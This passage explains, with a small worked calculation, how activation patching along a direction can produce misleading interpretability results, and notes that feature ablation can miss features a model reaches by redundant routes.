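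Even a successful and well-controlled change can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss an example from Makelov and colleagues (2024), which a small calculation illustrates. Suppose one coordinate of an activation follows a concept but has no effect on the output, while a second coordinate would affect the output but is always 0 in normal use. The activation is (1, 0) on one prompt and (−1, 0) on another. If a researcher patches the second activation by replacing its component along the direction (1, 1) with the first's, it becomes (0, 1). The output changes because the patch has made the concept act through the second coordinate, which the model doesn't normally use.

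Researchers can also wrongly conclude that a model doesn't use a feature, because deleting the feature may change little if the model has another way to reach the same answer.
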